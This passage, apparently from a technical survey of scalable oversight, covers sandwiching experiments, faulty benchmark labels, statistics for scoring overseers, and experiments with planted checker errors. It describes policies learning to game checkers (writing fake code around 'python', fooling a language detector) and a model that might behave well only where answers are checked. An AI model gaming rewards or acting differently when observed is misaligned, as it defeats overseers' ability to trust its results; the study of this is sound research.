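Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first such experiment in 2022. They used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, too short to read the story, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from high-school to professional level. For each set, five people answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant and another 100 without it. One person in each group scored far higher than the rest without help (84% and 89%) and beat the model. The experimenters excluded both because the experiment was meant to test people with a model more accurate than they were.

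| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, one person working with the model closed about two fifths of the gap between the best model result and the expert estimate. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess by the test's creators. The participants were also overconfident. Of the MMLU answers on which their combined vote was most confident, 81% were right.

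The experiment was simpler than Cotra's proposal. Nobody trained the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they didn't have to work out without feedback whether their method was reliable enough to use, which Anthropic describes as a major difficulty of scalable oversight.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) later reanalysed the data and offered a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People could have done well by answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. As a rough calculation, if a person either knows an answer or picks one of four options at random, 57.2% accuracy means knowing about 43% of the answers. Copying the model's direct answers to the other questions would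 raise the score to about 76%, almost exactly what participants achieved. This assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on questions they find hard, so it doesn't prove that they simply deferred to the model. But participants in a sandwiching experiment have to beat this baseline to show that they can judge the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own study with 192 people. The questions required specialist knowledge, and GPT-4 answered 75% of them correctly. Across this study and a second one, they found no overall advantage for the simple methods they tried, although reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In the second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

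Other researchers have made the gap in expertise wider or more realistic. For GPQA, a set of science questions, people with PhD-level training wrote the questions, others in the same subfield confirmed that they could answer them, and experts from other sciences did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts use a model to specify software they want, and an expert who did not help write the specification judges how well it reflects what the non-experts meant. This comes closer to the original proposal because an expert assesses open-ended work.

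Expert time is expensive, and some questions are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) presents a way to use specialists who can only rule answers out. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to say that an illness isn't a heart disease without being able to name it. If each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong options at random, a model that answers wrongly picks the excluded option a third of the time. A model that picks it on 10% of all questions is therefore wrong on about 30%. Any sampling error in the 10% also triples in the estimate, but researchers can reduce the error by adding a small number of ordinary labels.

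### Planted and annotated flaws

If the overseer's job is to find mistakes, the tester needs outputs whose mistakes experts have already located. FindTheFlaws consists of five datasets covering medicine, mathematics and science, and programming, along with sentence-by-sentence answers on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flaws are mistakes that language models made naturally. Experts wrote others themselves, or asked a model to insert an error and then checked the result. The overseer can read the whole solution but may lack the ability to see what is wrong with it.

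Recchia and colleagues scored models on whether they recognised a flawed solution and whether they found the flaw that the expert had marked. GPT-4o recognised flawed science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it was worse at identifying the flaw. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this difference. An overseer that rejects flawed solutions without identifying the flaw may be relying on cues that stop working on harder problems.

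These labels take a lot of work and still contain doubtful cases. Experts judged only 222 of 319 medical items clear enough to use. On those items, a single clinician's verdicts scored 0.55 against labels based on several clinicians' views, while the best model scored 0.94. The questions were deliberately difficult, but the result is a reason not to treat one expert's opinion as the truth. Planted flaws may also differ from the mistakes a policy makes when training rewards it for convincing the overseer. By the time of the study, the best models matched or beat the human baseline on most of the datasets, so the datasets are now more useful for testing a weak model as overseer than for testing people.

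### Outcomes that arrive later

Sometimes nobody can label an output when the overseer judges it, but the label becomes available later. Forecasts turn out to be right or wrong, and users find bugs in new software. The 19 regressions in Bun are labels of this kind. The tester doesn't need to simulate a knowledge gap, because nobody had the answer when the overseer judged the output, and the answer couldn't have been in a model's training data.

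Labels based on what happens after an output is used take time to collect, and a missing complaint doesn't prove that the output was good. If only approved outputs go into use, the tester learns what share of approvals were bad but nothing about the rejected outputs, and so can't calculate either the true or the false positive rate. Where it is safe, the tester can solve this by also putting a random sample of rejected outputs into use.

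### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these sources produce some wrong labels, even when they are prepared carefully. Three software engineers independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. That means at least 16% of the full set of 500 problems is seriously faulty.

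The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions failed unless they happened to use that name. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated process with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. Both reviewed only 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so there may be more. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's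 tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, a fault that lets bad work pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, a narrower category than OpenAI's "broken".

To see how such errors affect $J$, suppose the earlier overseer, with a true positive rate of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.20 ($J = 0.65$), judges 400 good outputs and 600 bad ones. The reference labels are wrong for 25% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones, independently of the overseer's mistakes.

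| Reference label | Truly good | Truly bad | Total | Overseer approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 300 | 30 | 330 | 261 (79%) |
| "Bad" | 100 | 570 | 670 | 199 (30%) |

The measured $J$ is 0.49 instead of 0.65. In general, if $a$ is the share of "good" labels that are right and $b$ the share of "bad" labels that are right, each measured rate is a mixture of the two true ones:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{measured}} = a\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-b)\,\mathrm{TPR} + b\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

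$$J_{\text{measured}} = (a+b-1)\,J$$

Here $a$ is 0.91 and $b$ is 0.85, so the measured $J$ is 76% of the true one. Independent errors pull $J$ towards zero but don't change its sign, as long as the labels are better than chance. A tester can estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking a random sample of the labels, then divide the measured $J$ by $a+b-1$ to correct the bias. The number of labels this takes is decided at the scoring stage.

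The same label errors distort the measured $J$ more on hard problems, where fewer outputs are good. If only 100 of the 1,000 outputs are good, $a$ falls to 0.63 and the measured $J$ to 0.39, although the overseer is as accurate as before. A tester comparing easy and hard problems would mistake this drop in label quality for a drop in the overseer's accuracy.

Errors that the overseer shares with the reference labels make us overestimate its accuracy, which is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the overseer is another test suite with exactly the same faults as the reference tests. It agrees with every label, so its measured $J$ is 1, but its true $J$ is only 0.70. Training would then teach the policy to produce the bad outputs that both suites accept, and checking against the reference labels would not reveal the problem. The overseer and the labels are likely to share some errors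 whenever they come from similar models or from people working with the same incomplete instructions. It is worth paying for labels from an independent source, even if there are fewer of them.

### Whether checkable tasks represent uncheckable ones

Most of these sources don't work on the tasks scalable oversight is meant for, where nobody can find the answer. In a longer version of *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) warn that success on a test may not carry over to complex real work if the test needed no specialist expertise or was difficult only because the judge had limited information.

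There is reason to expect tasks with answer keys to differ from those without, because a task usually has an answer key when somebody could justify the answer fairly briefly. Some of a model's best judgements may have no such justification. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to argue about which word comes next in a document. It may correctly identify the most likely word from patterns it can't explain, yet find another word easier to defend. A judge who rewards good arguments would then push it towards the wrong answer. Bowman similarly concedes that his form of debate fails if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

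Cotra replies that if a technique lets non-experts match experts in several fields without those experts' help, it has a good chance of still working once the model surpasses the experts too. This relies on the technique generalising, which testers can check on a small scale. They can train judges in fields with known answers, then test them in a harder, unfamiliar field whose answers the testers have withheld. Bowman called this kind of transfer a big open question. Testers can also sort tasks by difficulty and check whether $J$, corrected for label errors, falls as the tasks get harder.

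Failure on tasks with known answers is probably better evidence than success. An overseer that can't tell right answers from wrong ones on these tasks is unlikely to do better where the answers are unknown, so testing can rule out a method even if it can't show that the method works.

These replies are weakest if the policy can tell which tasks have an answer key. It could then be honest on those tasks and careless on the rest, and only a check that needs no labels would have a chance of catching it. Cotra admits that her proposal doesn't directly address a model that behaves well only while it knows it is in training. The concern has some basis in current models, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being evaluated.

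## Scoring the overseer against the reference labels

A tester who has reference labels can estimate how useful an overseer's verdicts would be for training. The calculation is short, but the result will be misleading if the tester samples outputs from the wrong model, pools the prompts or chooses an unsuitable statistic.

### The procedure

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from the set that training will use.
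2. Sample several outputs for each prompt, say eight, from the policy that training will start from, with the same randomness setting and length limit as in training.
3. Have the overseer judge every output with the instructions, tools and time it will have during training.
4. Get reference labels from people or tools that haven't seen the verdicts.
5. Compare verdicts with labels within each prompt, then combine the prompts.
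6. Calculate an interval for the result by resampling whole prompts.

Adjustments to the overseer, such as rewording its instructions or moving its pass mark, should use a separate set of labels. Otherwise the overseer will look better in the test than it will be in training. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives this advice for pass marks and recommends setting them where $J$ is highest.

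The fifth step needs some care. Eight outputs give only rough error rates for a prompt, and when all eight are good or all eight are bad, one of the two rates doesn't exist. Averaging the prompts' separate values of $J$ therefore works badly. It is better to use the fact that the covariance within a prompt equals $J\,p(1-p)$, and to add up both parts before dividing:

$$J_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_x \mathrm{Cov}_x(S,T)}{\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)}$$

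The sums run over prompts $x$, and $p_x$ is the share of bad outputs for prompt $x$. Suppose five of the eight outputs for a prompt are good, and the overseer approves four of those five and one of the three bad ones. The covariance is 0.109 and $p_x(1-p_x)$ is 0.234, so $J$ for this prompt is 0.47. A prompt with only good or only bad outputs adds zero to both sums, as it should, because the policy has nothing to learn from it.

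If the developer plans to use GRPO, the tester can also calculate the advantages that the algorithm would assign to the sampled outputs. In the same group of eight, each approved output gets an advantage of +0.77 and each rejected one gets −1.29. Multiplying each advantage by the output's label (1 for good, 0 for bad) and averaging gives 0.23. A perfect overseer would give 0.48, so this overseer provides 47% of the ideal push towards good outputs. This calculation also works for graded scores and accounts for groups in which every output gets the same verdict.

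Eight outputs are too few to show whether $J$ is negative on a single prompt, so the tester can group prompts by subject, difficulty or source and calculate $J$ for each group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly allows the judge's true and false positive rates to differ between regions of the outputs when estimating a model's performance.

### How accuracy can favour the worse overseer

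Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are correct and a developer has to choose between two overseers. Each judges the same 1,000 outputs.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs approved, out of 800 | 720 | 480 |
| Bad outputs approved, out of 200 | 120 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| J | 0.30 | 0.50 |
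| MCC | 0.33 | 0.40 |

A judges 720 good outputs and 80 bad ones correctly, or 800 of 1,000, for an accuracy of 0.80. B judges 480 and 180 correctly, for an accuracy of 0.66. But an overseer that approved everything would also have an accuracy of 0.80, and its $J$ would be zero. Good outputs have four times the weight of bad ones in accuracy here because there are four times as many of them, so A scores higher by approving freely.

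The policy learns faster from B than from A, by about 22% if groups are large, based on the ratio of the two MCCs. In groups of eight, the lead grows to about 40%, because A approves all eight outputs in a quarter of the groups and the policy learns nothing from those. On harder prompts, where only 20% of outputs are good, the policy would learn about twice as fast from B even with large groups. As the policy approaches perfection, B's lead shrinks to about 2%.

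### How pooling can make a useless overseer look good

The overseer in the earlier example, which can tell easy problems from hard ones but not right answers from wrong ones, gets a misleading $J$. We can see why from the counts when it judges 500 answers to one easy prompt and 500 to one hard prompt.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
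| Easy prompt | 405 of 450 | 45 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hard prompt | 5 of 50 | 45 of 450 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both together | 410 of 500 | 90 of 500 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |

The pooled covariance between verdict and label is 0.64 × 0.25, or 0.16. It is the sum of the average covariance within prompts and the covariance between the prompts' averages. The approval rates, 0.9 and 0.1, each lie 0.4 from their mean, and so do the shares of right answers. The covariance between prompts is therefore 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, which leaves an average covariance of zero within prompts. Because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, the verdicts would be no better for it than coin flips.

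Other pooled statistics are just as misleading. The overseer's pooled accuracy and MCC are 82% and 0.64. If it scored every easy answer 0.9 and every hard answer 0.1, its scores would also match the answers' actual chances of being correct.

A tester can detect the problem by randomly shuffling the verdicts among each prompt's outputs and recalculating the pooled $J$. If $J$ barely changes, it came from differences between prompts.

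### Choosing a statistic

The best statistic depends on what the verdicts are for. Collot and colleagues consider how to choose a judge for comparing models. If a share $x$ of a model's outputs is good, the judge approves a share $\mathrm{TPR}\,x + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-x)$. A true difference of $\Delta x$ between two models therefore appears as $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\Delta x = J\,\Delta x$, so a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 makes a 10-point difference look like 5 points. They recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of bad outputs rejected. It equals $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks judges in the same order as $J$.

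They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which had to rank five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of approvals that are right, and ignores the bad outputs that the judge correctly rejects. Macro-F1 averages F1 with the equivalent score for bad outputs, but it still changes with the share of good outputs. In the example with overseers A and B, macro-F1 is 0.66 for A and 0.63 for B, so choosing by it would select the wrong overseer.

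Collot and colleagues want a statistic that doesn't depend on how many outputs are good. For training, that dependence can be useful, since the share of good outputs affects how fast the policy learns. In one of their real cases, 20% of the items were positive. One judge flagged 25% of the positive items and 2.5% of the negative ones, for a $J$ of 0.225. A stricter judge flagged 20% of the positive items and no negative ones, for a $J$ of 0.20. Balanced accuracy ranks the looser judge higher, while the MCC, which the paper doesn't report, is higher for the stricter judge (0.41 versus 0.35). But if a developer used these verdicts as rewards in groups of eight, the looser judge would come out about 8% ahead, because the stricter one would flag nothing in 72% of groups. When two overseers are this close, it makes sense to work through the training algorithm's arithmetic with the real group size.

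| Statistic | What it measures | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that match the label | About half of the outputs are good, or the overseer compares pairs |
| Macro-F1 | Average of the F1 scores for good and bad outputs | Comparing with published results on the same data |
| J or balanced accuracy | How much more often good outputs pass than bad ones | Deciding whether training can help, or comparing overseers across datasets |
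| MCC | Correlation between verdict and label | Estimating learning speed at the policy's current success rate |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a good output scores above a bad one | Judging graded scores before choosing a pass mark |
| Calibration | Whether outputs scored 0.8 are good 80% of the time | Acting on individual scores, or estimating how many outputs are good |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of comparisons in which the better output gets the top score | Testing reward models |

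The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the pass mark moves. The area under it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for one that separates good from bad perfectly. On the datasets Collot and colleagues used, this area had a correlation of 0.88 with $J$, compared with only 0.56 for F1. The area includes pass marks that nobody would use, so once a developer has chosen a pass mark, $J$ at that mark is more relevant. The developer also has to calculate the area within each prompt. The overseer that gives 0.9 to all answers to easy prompts and 0.1 to all answers to hard ones has a pooled area of 0.90 but an area of 0.5 on each prompt.

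Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for training. An overseer that gives 0.8 to every answer to a prompt is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers are right, but the policy can't learn from identical scores. An overseer whose scores are all half as large as they should be is poorly calibrated, but GRPO cancels the error when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores.

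Ranking accuracy avoids the pooling problem because it compares outputs for the same prompt. If each output is either right or wrong and ties count as half, accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong output equals the area under the ROC curve for that prompt. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the spread of the scores, which needs a separate check.

### How many labels a test needs

If the outputs are independent, the standard error of $J$ is

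$$\mathrm{SE}(J)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_{\text{good}}}+\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_{\text{bad}}}}$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. With 1,000 labels, overseer A's $J$ is 0.30 ± 0.07 and B's is 0.50 ± 0.05. Before the test the tester doesn't know the two rates, but can plan for the worst case, in which both are 0.5:

| Share of good outputs | Labels for ±0.10 | Labels for ±0.05 |
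|---|---|---|
| 50% | 390 | 1,540 |
| 80% | 600 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 1,070 | 4,270 |
| 1% | 9,700 | 38,800 |

The rarer good or bad outputs are, the more outputs the tester has to label to find enough of them. Verdicts are usually easier to collect than labels, so the tester can collect the verdicts first and, if good outputs are rare, label a larger share of the approved outputs than of the rejected ones. The tester then needs to weight the counts to correct for the uneven sampling.

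These figures are too low when several outputs come from each prompt, because an overseer that misjudges one answer to a problem is likely to misjudge others. With eight outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between errors on the same prompt, the tester needs 2.4 times as many labels. To calculate a 95% confidence interval for $J$ that accounts for this correlation, the tester can draw whole prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recalculate $J$, and repeat this at least a thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

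Mistakes in the reference labels increase the number of labels needed. In the earlier example of faulty labels, the measured $J$ was 76% of the true one. Dividing by 0.76 corrects the bias but also widens the interval, so reaching the same precision takes 1.7 times as many labels. The 0.76 is also an estimate, and if the tester gets it by checking 200 labels of each kind, that alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.05 to a $J$ of 0.65.

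Collot and colleagues found that extra labels brought little benefit beyond about 1,000 to 2,000. But they drew their simulated judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, so most of the judges differed greatly. Telling apart two similar judges, with $J$ of 0.50 and 0.55, can take about 3,100 labels even when half of the outputs are good. Scoring individual verdicts also helps. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) found that measuring how often judges agreed with people on single comparisons separated the judges with far fewer prompts than checking whether they ranked whole models in the right order.

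A developer who wants to use fewer labels can have a judge model grade a large number of outputs, then use a small labelled sample to correct the bias in its verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no such correction can cut the number of labels needed by more than half if the judge is no better than the model it grades.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge answers it itself and approves any answer that matches its own. With unlimited verdicts, the best simple correction saves a share of labels equal to the square of the MCC. If the judge and the policy are both right 80% of the time, the MCC is highest when they never make the same mistake, and the judge then saves 37.5% of the labels. This maximum approaches half only as both approach perfect accuracy. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings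 in practice.

This limit applies to estimating how often a policy is right. In scalable oversight the overseer is often weaker than the policy, so its verdicts can't replace most of the labels for that estimate. They can't replace the labels used to measure the overseer's own $J$ either.

### Whether the scores predict training results

A benchmark score is useful to a developer only if higher-scoring overseers produce better models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this for reward models. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and other areas. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%.

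The benchmark predicted results well for best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small language model, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models chose the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the scores of the answers they chose. The researchers deliberately used a weak model because stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to choose between. The correlation may therefore be lower for a policy that already does well.

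Predictions for RLHF were weaker. Malik and colleagues trained the same small model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The small model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The reward models were built from either Tulu language models, the family the small model also came from, or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
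|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Tulu models, prompts similar to the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu model, some preferences reversed | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu model, some preferences reversed | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu model, some preferences reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Two Tulu models, different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three Llama Instruct models | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

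The benchmark identified reward models that were useless or harmful. The one that scored 21.9, close to guessing, left the policy's performance unchanged, and the one that scored far below guessing made the policy much worse. The covariance condition predicts both results. Among the nine suitable models, however, a 19-point difference in benchmark score corresponded to almost no difference in the trained policy's performance. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so these figures would not show any decline late in training.

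The Llama Instruct reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best selections, but training with them barely improved the policy. The 16 answers came from the same model that PPO started from, so these reward models could evidently rank the starting policy's answers, at least on the test prompts. The problem may therefore begin once training changes the policy's outputs. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model and its relatives, which might pull a policy towards another model's habits. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

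Shang and colleagues ran a similar test with four small policies and 13 reward models. They trained each policy with each reward model three times and treated another reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth. Across reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with true improvement. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy, for example, the reward model with the highest published benchmark score (84.1) produced the second-smallest improvement, while the one with the lowest (30.6) produced the second-largest.

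Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Sampling error may explain part of this, because all 13 accuracies lay between 77.8% and 86.4%, and each was measured on 500 prompts, with a margin of error of about ±3 points. The results also depend on a simulated truth, although they were similar when Shang and colleagues used a different reward model as the truth or had a GPT model compare the outputs.

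They argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts every error equally. Their theory divides errors by what they do to training:

- Harmful errors give a bad output too high a score. If it scores above the best output, the policy can learn to produce it. Even a middling score can stall training if the bad output is common.
- Harmless errors concern outputs that the policy hardly ever produces, or give an output a wrong score that is still below the policy's average. Training makes below-average outputs rarer, so it matters little exactly how low the score is.
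- Helpful errors give a low score to a common but mediocre output, which prevents the stall described earlier.

To apply this, Shang and colleagues revised how they calculated ranking accuracy. For each prompt, they sampled ten outputs from the policy to estimate its average score, and they stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if every worse output scored below that average. Suppose the average is 0.5, and a reward model gives the better output 0.2 and the worse one 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but the revised version doesn't, because training makes both outputs less likely. The revised version usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

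The exemption makes most sense when quality is a matter of degree. Shang and colleagues note that giving a low score to one of the best possible outputs can do harm. If outputs are simply right or wrong, every right output is one of the best, so a tester shouldn't excuse an overseer for rejecting one.

A reward model can have middling average accuracy and still ruin a policy. One of the 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward, ranked 82.8% of the training examples correctly, which put it in the middle of the group. OLMo-2-1B-SFT improved more with it than with any other reward model. But when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained with it, the GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's less than 1% of the time. The other 12 reward models all improved that policy. The revised accuracy of internlm2-1_8b-reward for that policy was 85.0%, again in the middle. Very high scores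 for a few kinds of bad output could cause such a collapse while hardly affecting an average over 500 prompts.

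## Finding the errors that training will reinforce

Two overseers with the same error rates can train very different models, because a policy can learn to trigger some kinds of mistake but not others. Random errors, which are equally likely on every output of the same quality, largely average out, as they did in the earlier noise experiments. A systematic error depends on a feature of the output or the problem, such as a particular word, an unusual format or a bug that no test covers. If an overseer always approves wrong outputs with that feature, it consistently rewards the policy for producing it.

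Suppose that 20% of a policy's outputs for a prompt are right, 5% are wrong but contain a feature that the overseer always accepts, and 75% are wrong in ways that the overseer rejects. If the overseer also approves every right output, its false positive rate is 5/80, or 6%, and its $J$ is 0.94. Under the growth law derived earlier, the shares of outputs with the same score grow by the same factor, so right outputs stay four times as common as wrong ones with the feature. Training removes the rejected outputs and then stops with 80% right. Every output now passes, so the false positive rate is 1 and $J$ is zero. If another overseer starts with the same true and false positive rates but errs at random, its $J$ stays at 0.94 and the policy can in theory become perfect.

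The calculation treats each output's probability as independent of the others. In a neural network, rewarding one output with the feature can make the feature more common everywhere, or the feature can become rarer as correct outputs become more likely, so the real result may be far from 80%.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues deliberately added both kinds of error to a perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate the right answer, so they could count the checker's mistakes throughout training. They trained the models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows the share of right answers on 500 further problems after training.

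| What the checker gets wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
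| Approves anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives did much more harm. When the checker approved answers within 10% of the correct one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. The model then had nothing left to learn from because almost every attempt earned the same reward.

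The two keywords led to different results because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code and gave an arbitrary number as its result, such as −33.054 instead of 79.637 for the sum above.

Systematic false negatives usually did less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever the checker rejects. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so its false negative rate was close to 1 at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. If the checker rejects every answer to a whole class of problems, the policy can't avoid the rejections, so it learns nothing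 about that class.

A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The initial false positive rate was lower than with the full range, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

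### What makes a rewarded error spread

To predict which features do the most harm, they measured whether outputs with a feature $t$ tend to be better or worse than the policy's other outputs. They call this the conditional advantage:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|Y_t|}\sum_{y\in Y_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $Y_t$ is the set of sampled outputs that contain the feature, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that output $y$ would get from a perfect overseer. In the earlier group of eight attempts, the two passes each had an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures each had −0.58. If three of the eight attempts contain the feature, the conditional advantage is 0.19 when one of those three is right and −0.58 when none is.

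They then trained OLMo about 60 times. In each run the checker approved any output that contained one chosen three-token phrase, and each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that always earned the reward | Outputs with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
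| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that usually accompany correct work tended to spread, and training then stalled at a middling level. Phrases that usually accompany wrong answers ruined the model if they were common at the start, but tended to die out if they were rare. The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering. The model stopped using "let me verify" and learned almost as well as it did with a perfect checker. Each phrase was tested in only one run, which isn't enough to determine an exact threshold between rare and common.

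The effect of an error also depends on how reliably the checker rewards it. When the checker approved "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the word at all. The starting policy also affects the outcome. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker didn't harm it.

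### Weak tests that people really use

Planted errors may be easier to exploit than the faults of a real checker. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the tests that come with MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and a later project, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Zhang then scored all ten models on 292 held-out problems, using extra tests.

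The arm trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, even though the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance.

The small gap is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because both arms improved by only about 2 points on the held-out problems. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that improvement. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training runs.

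Roughly 15% of the programs that the original tests approved during training failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these apparent false positives and found that about 48% contained real bugs, with a 95% interval from 36% to 61%. In the others, the extra tests were wrong, used invalid inputs, expected a different convention or timed out. The estimated share with real bugs started at 69% and fell as the audit ruled out more of these causes. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave estimates of 45% and 63%.

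Before training, Zhang had also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This audit predicted where training would reward apparent errors, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems (0.79 after controlling for difficulty). On the 77 problems it flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The audit was worse at predicting where the harm would appear. On held-out problems with weak tests, the arm trained on extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead for one model but 1.4 points behind for another.

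### Why the same kind of error did so much less harm

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results by distinguishing exploitable errors from other errors. They define an error as exploitable if the policy can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. That fits "python" but doesn't quite explain MBPP, where the models were already producing rewarded bugs before training.

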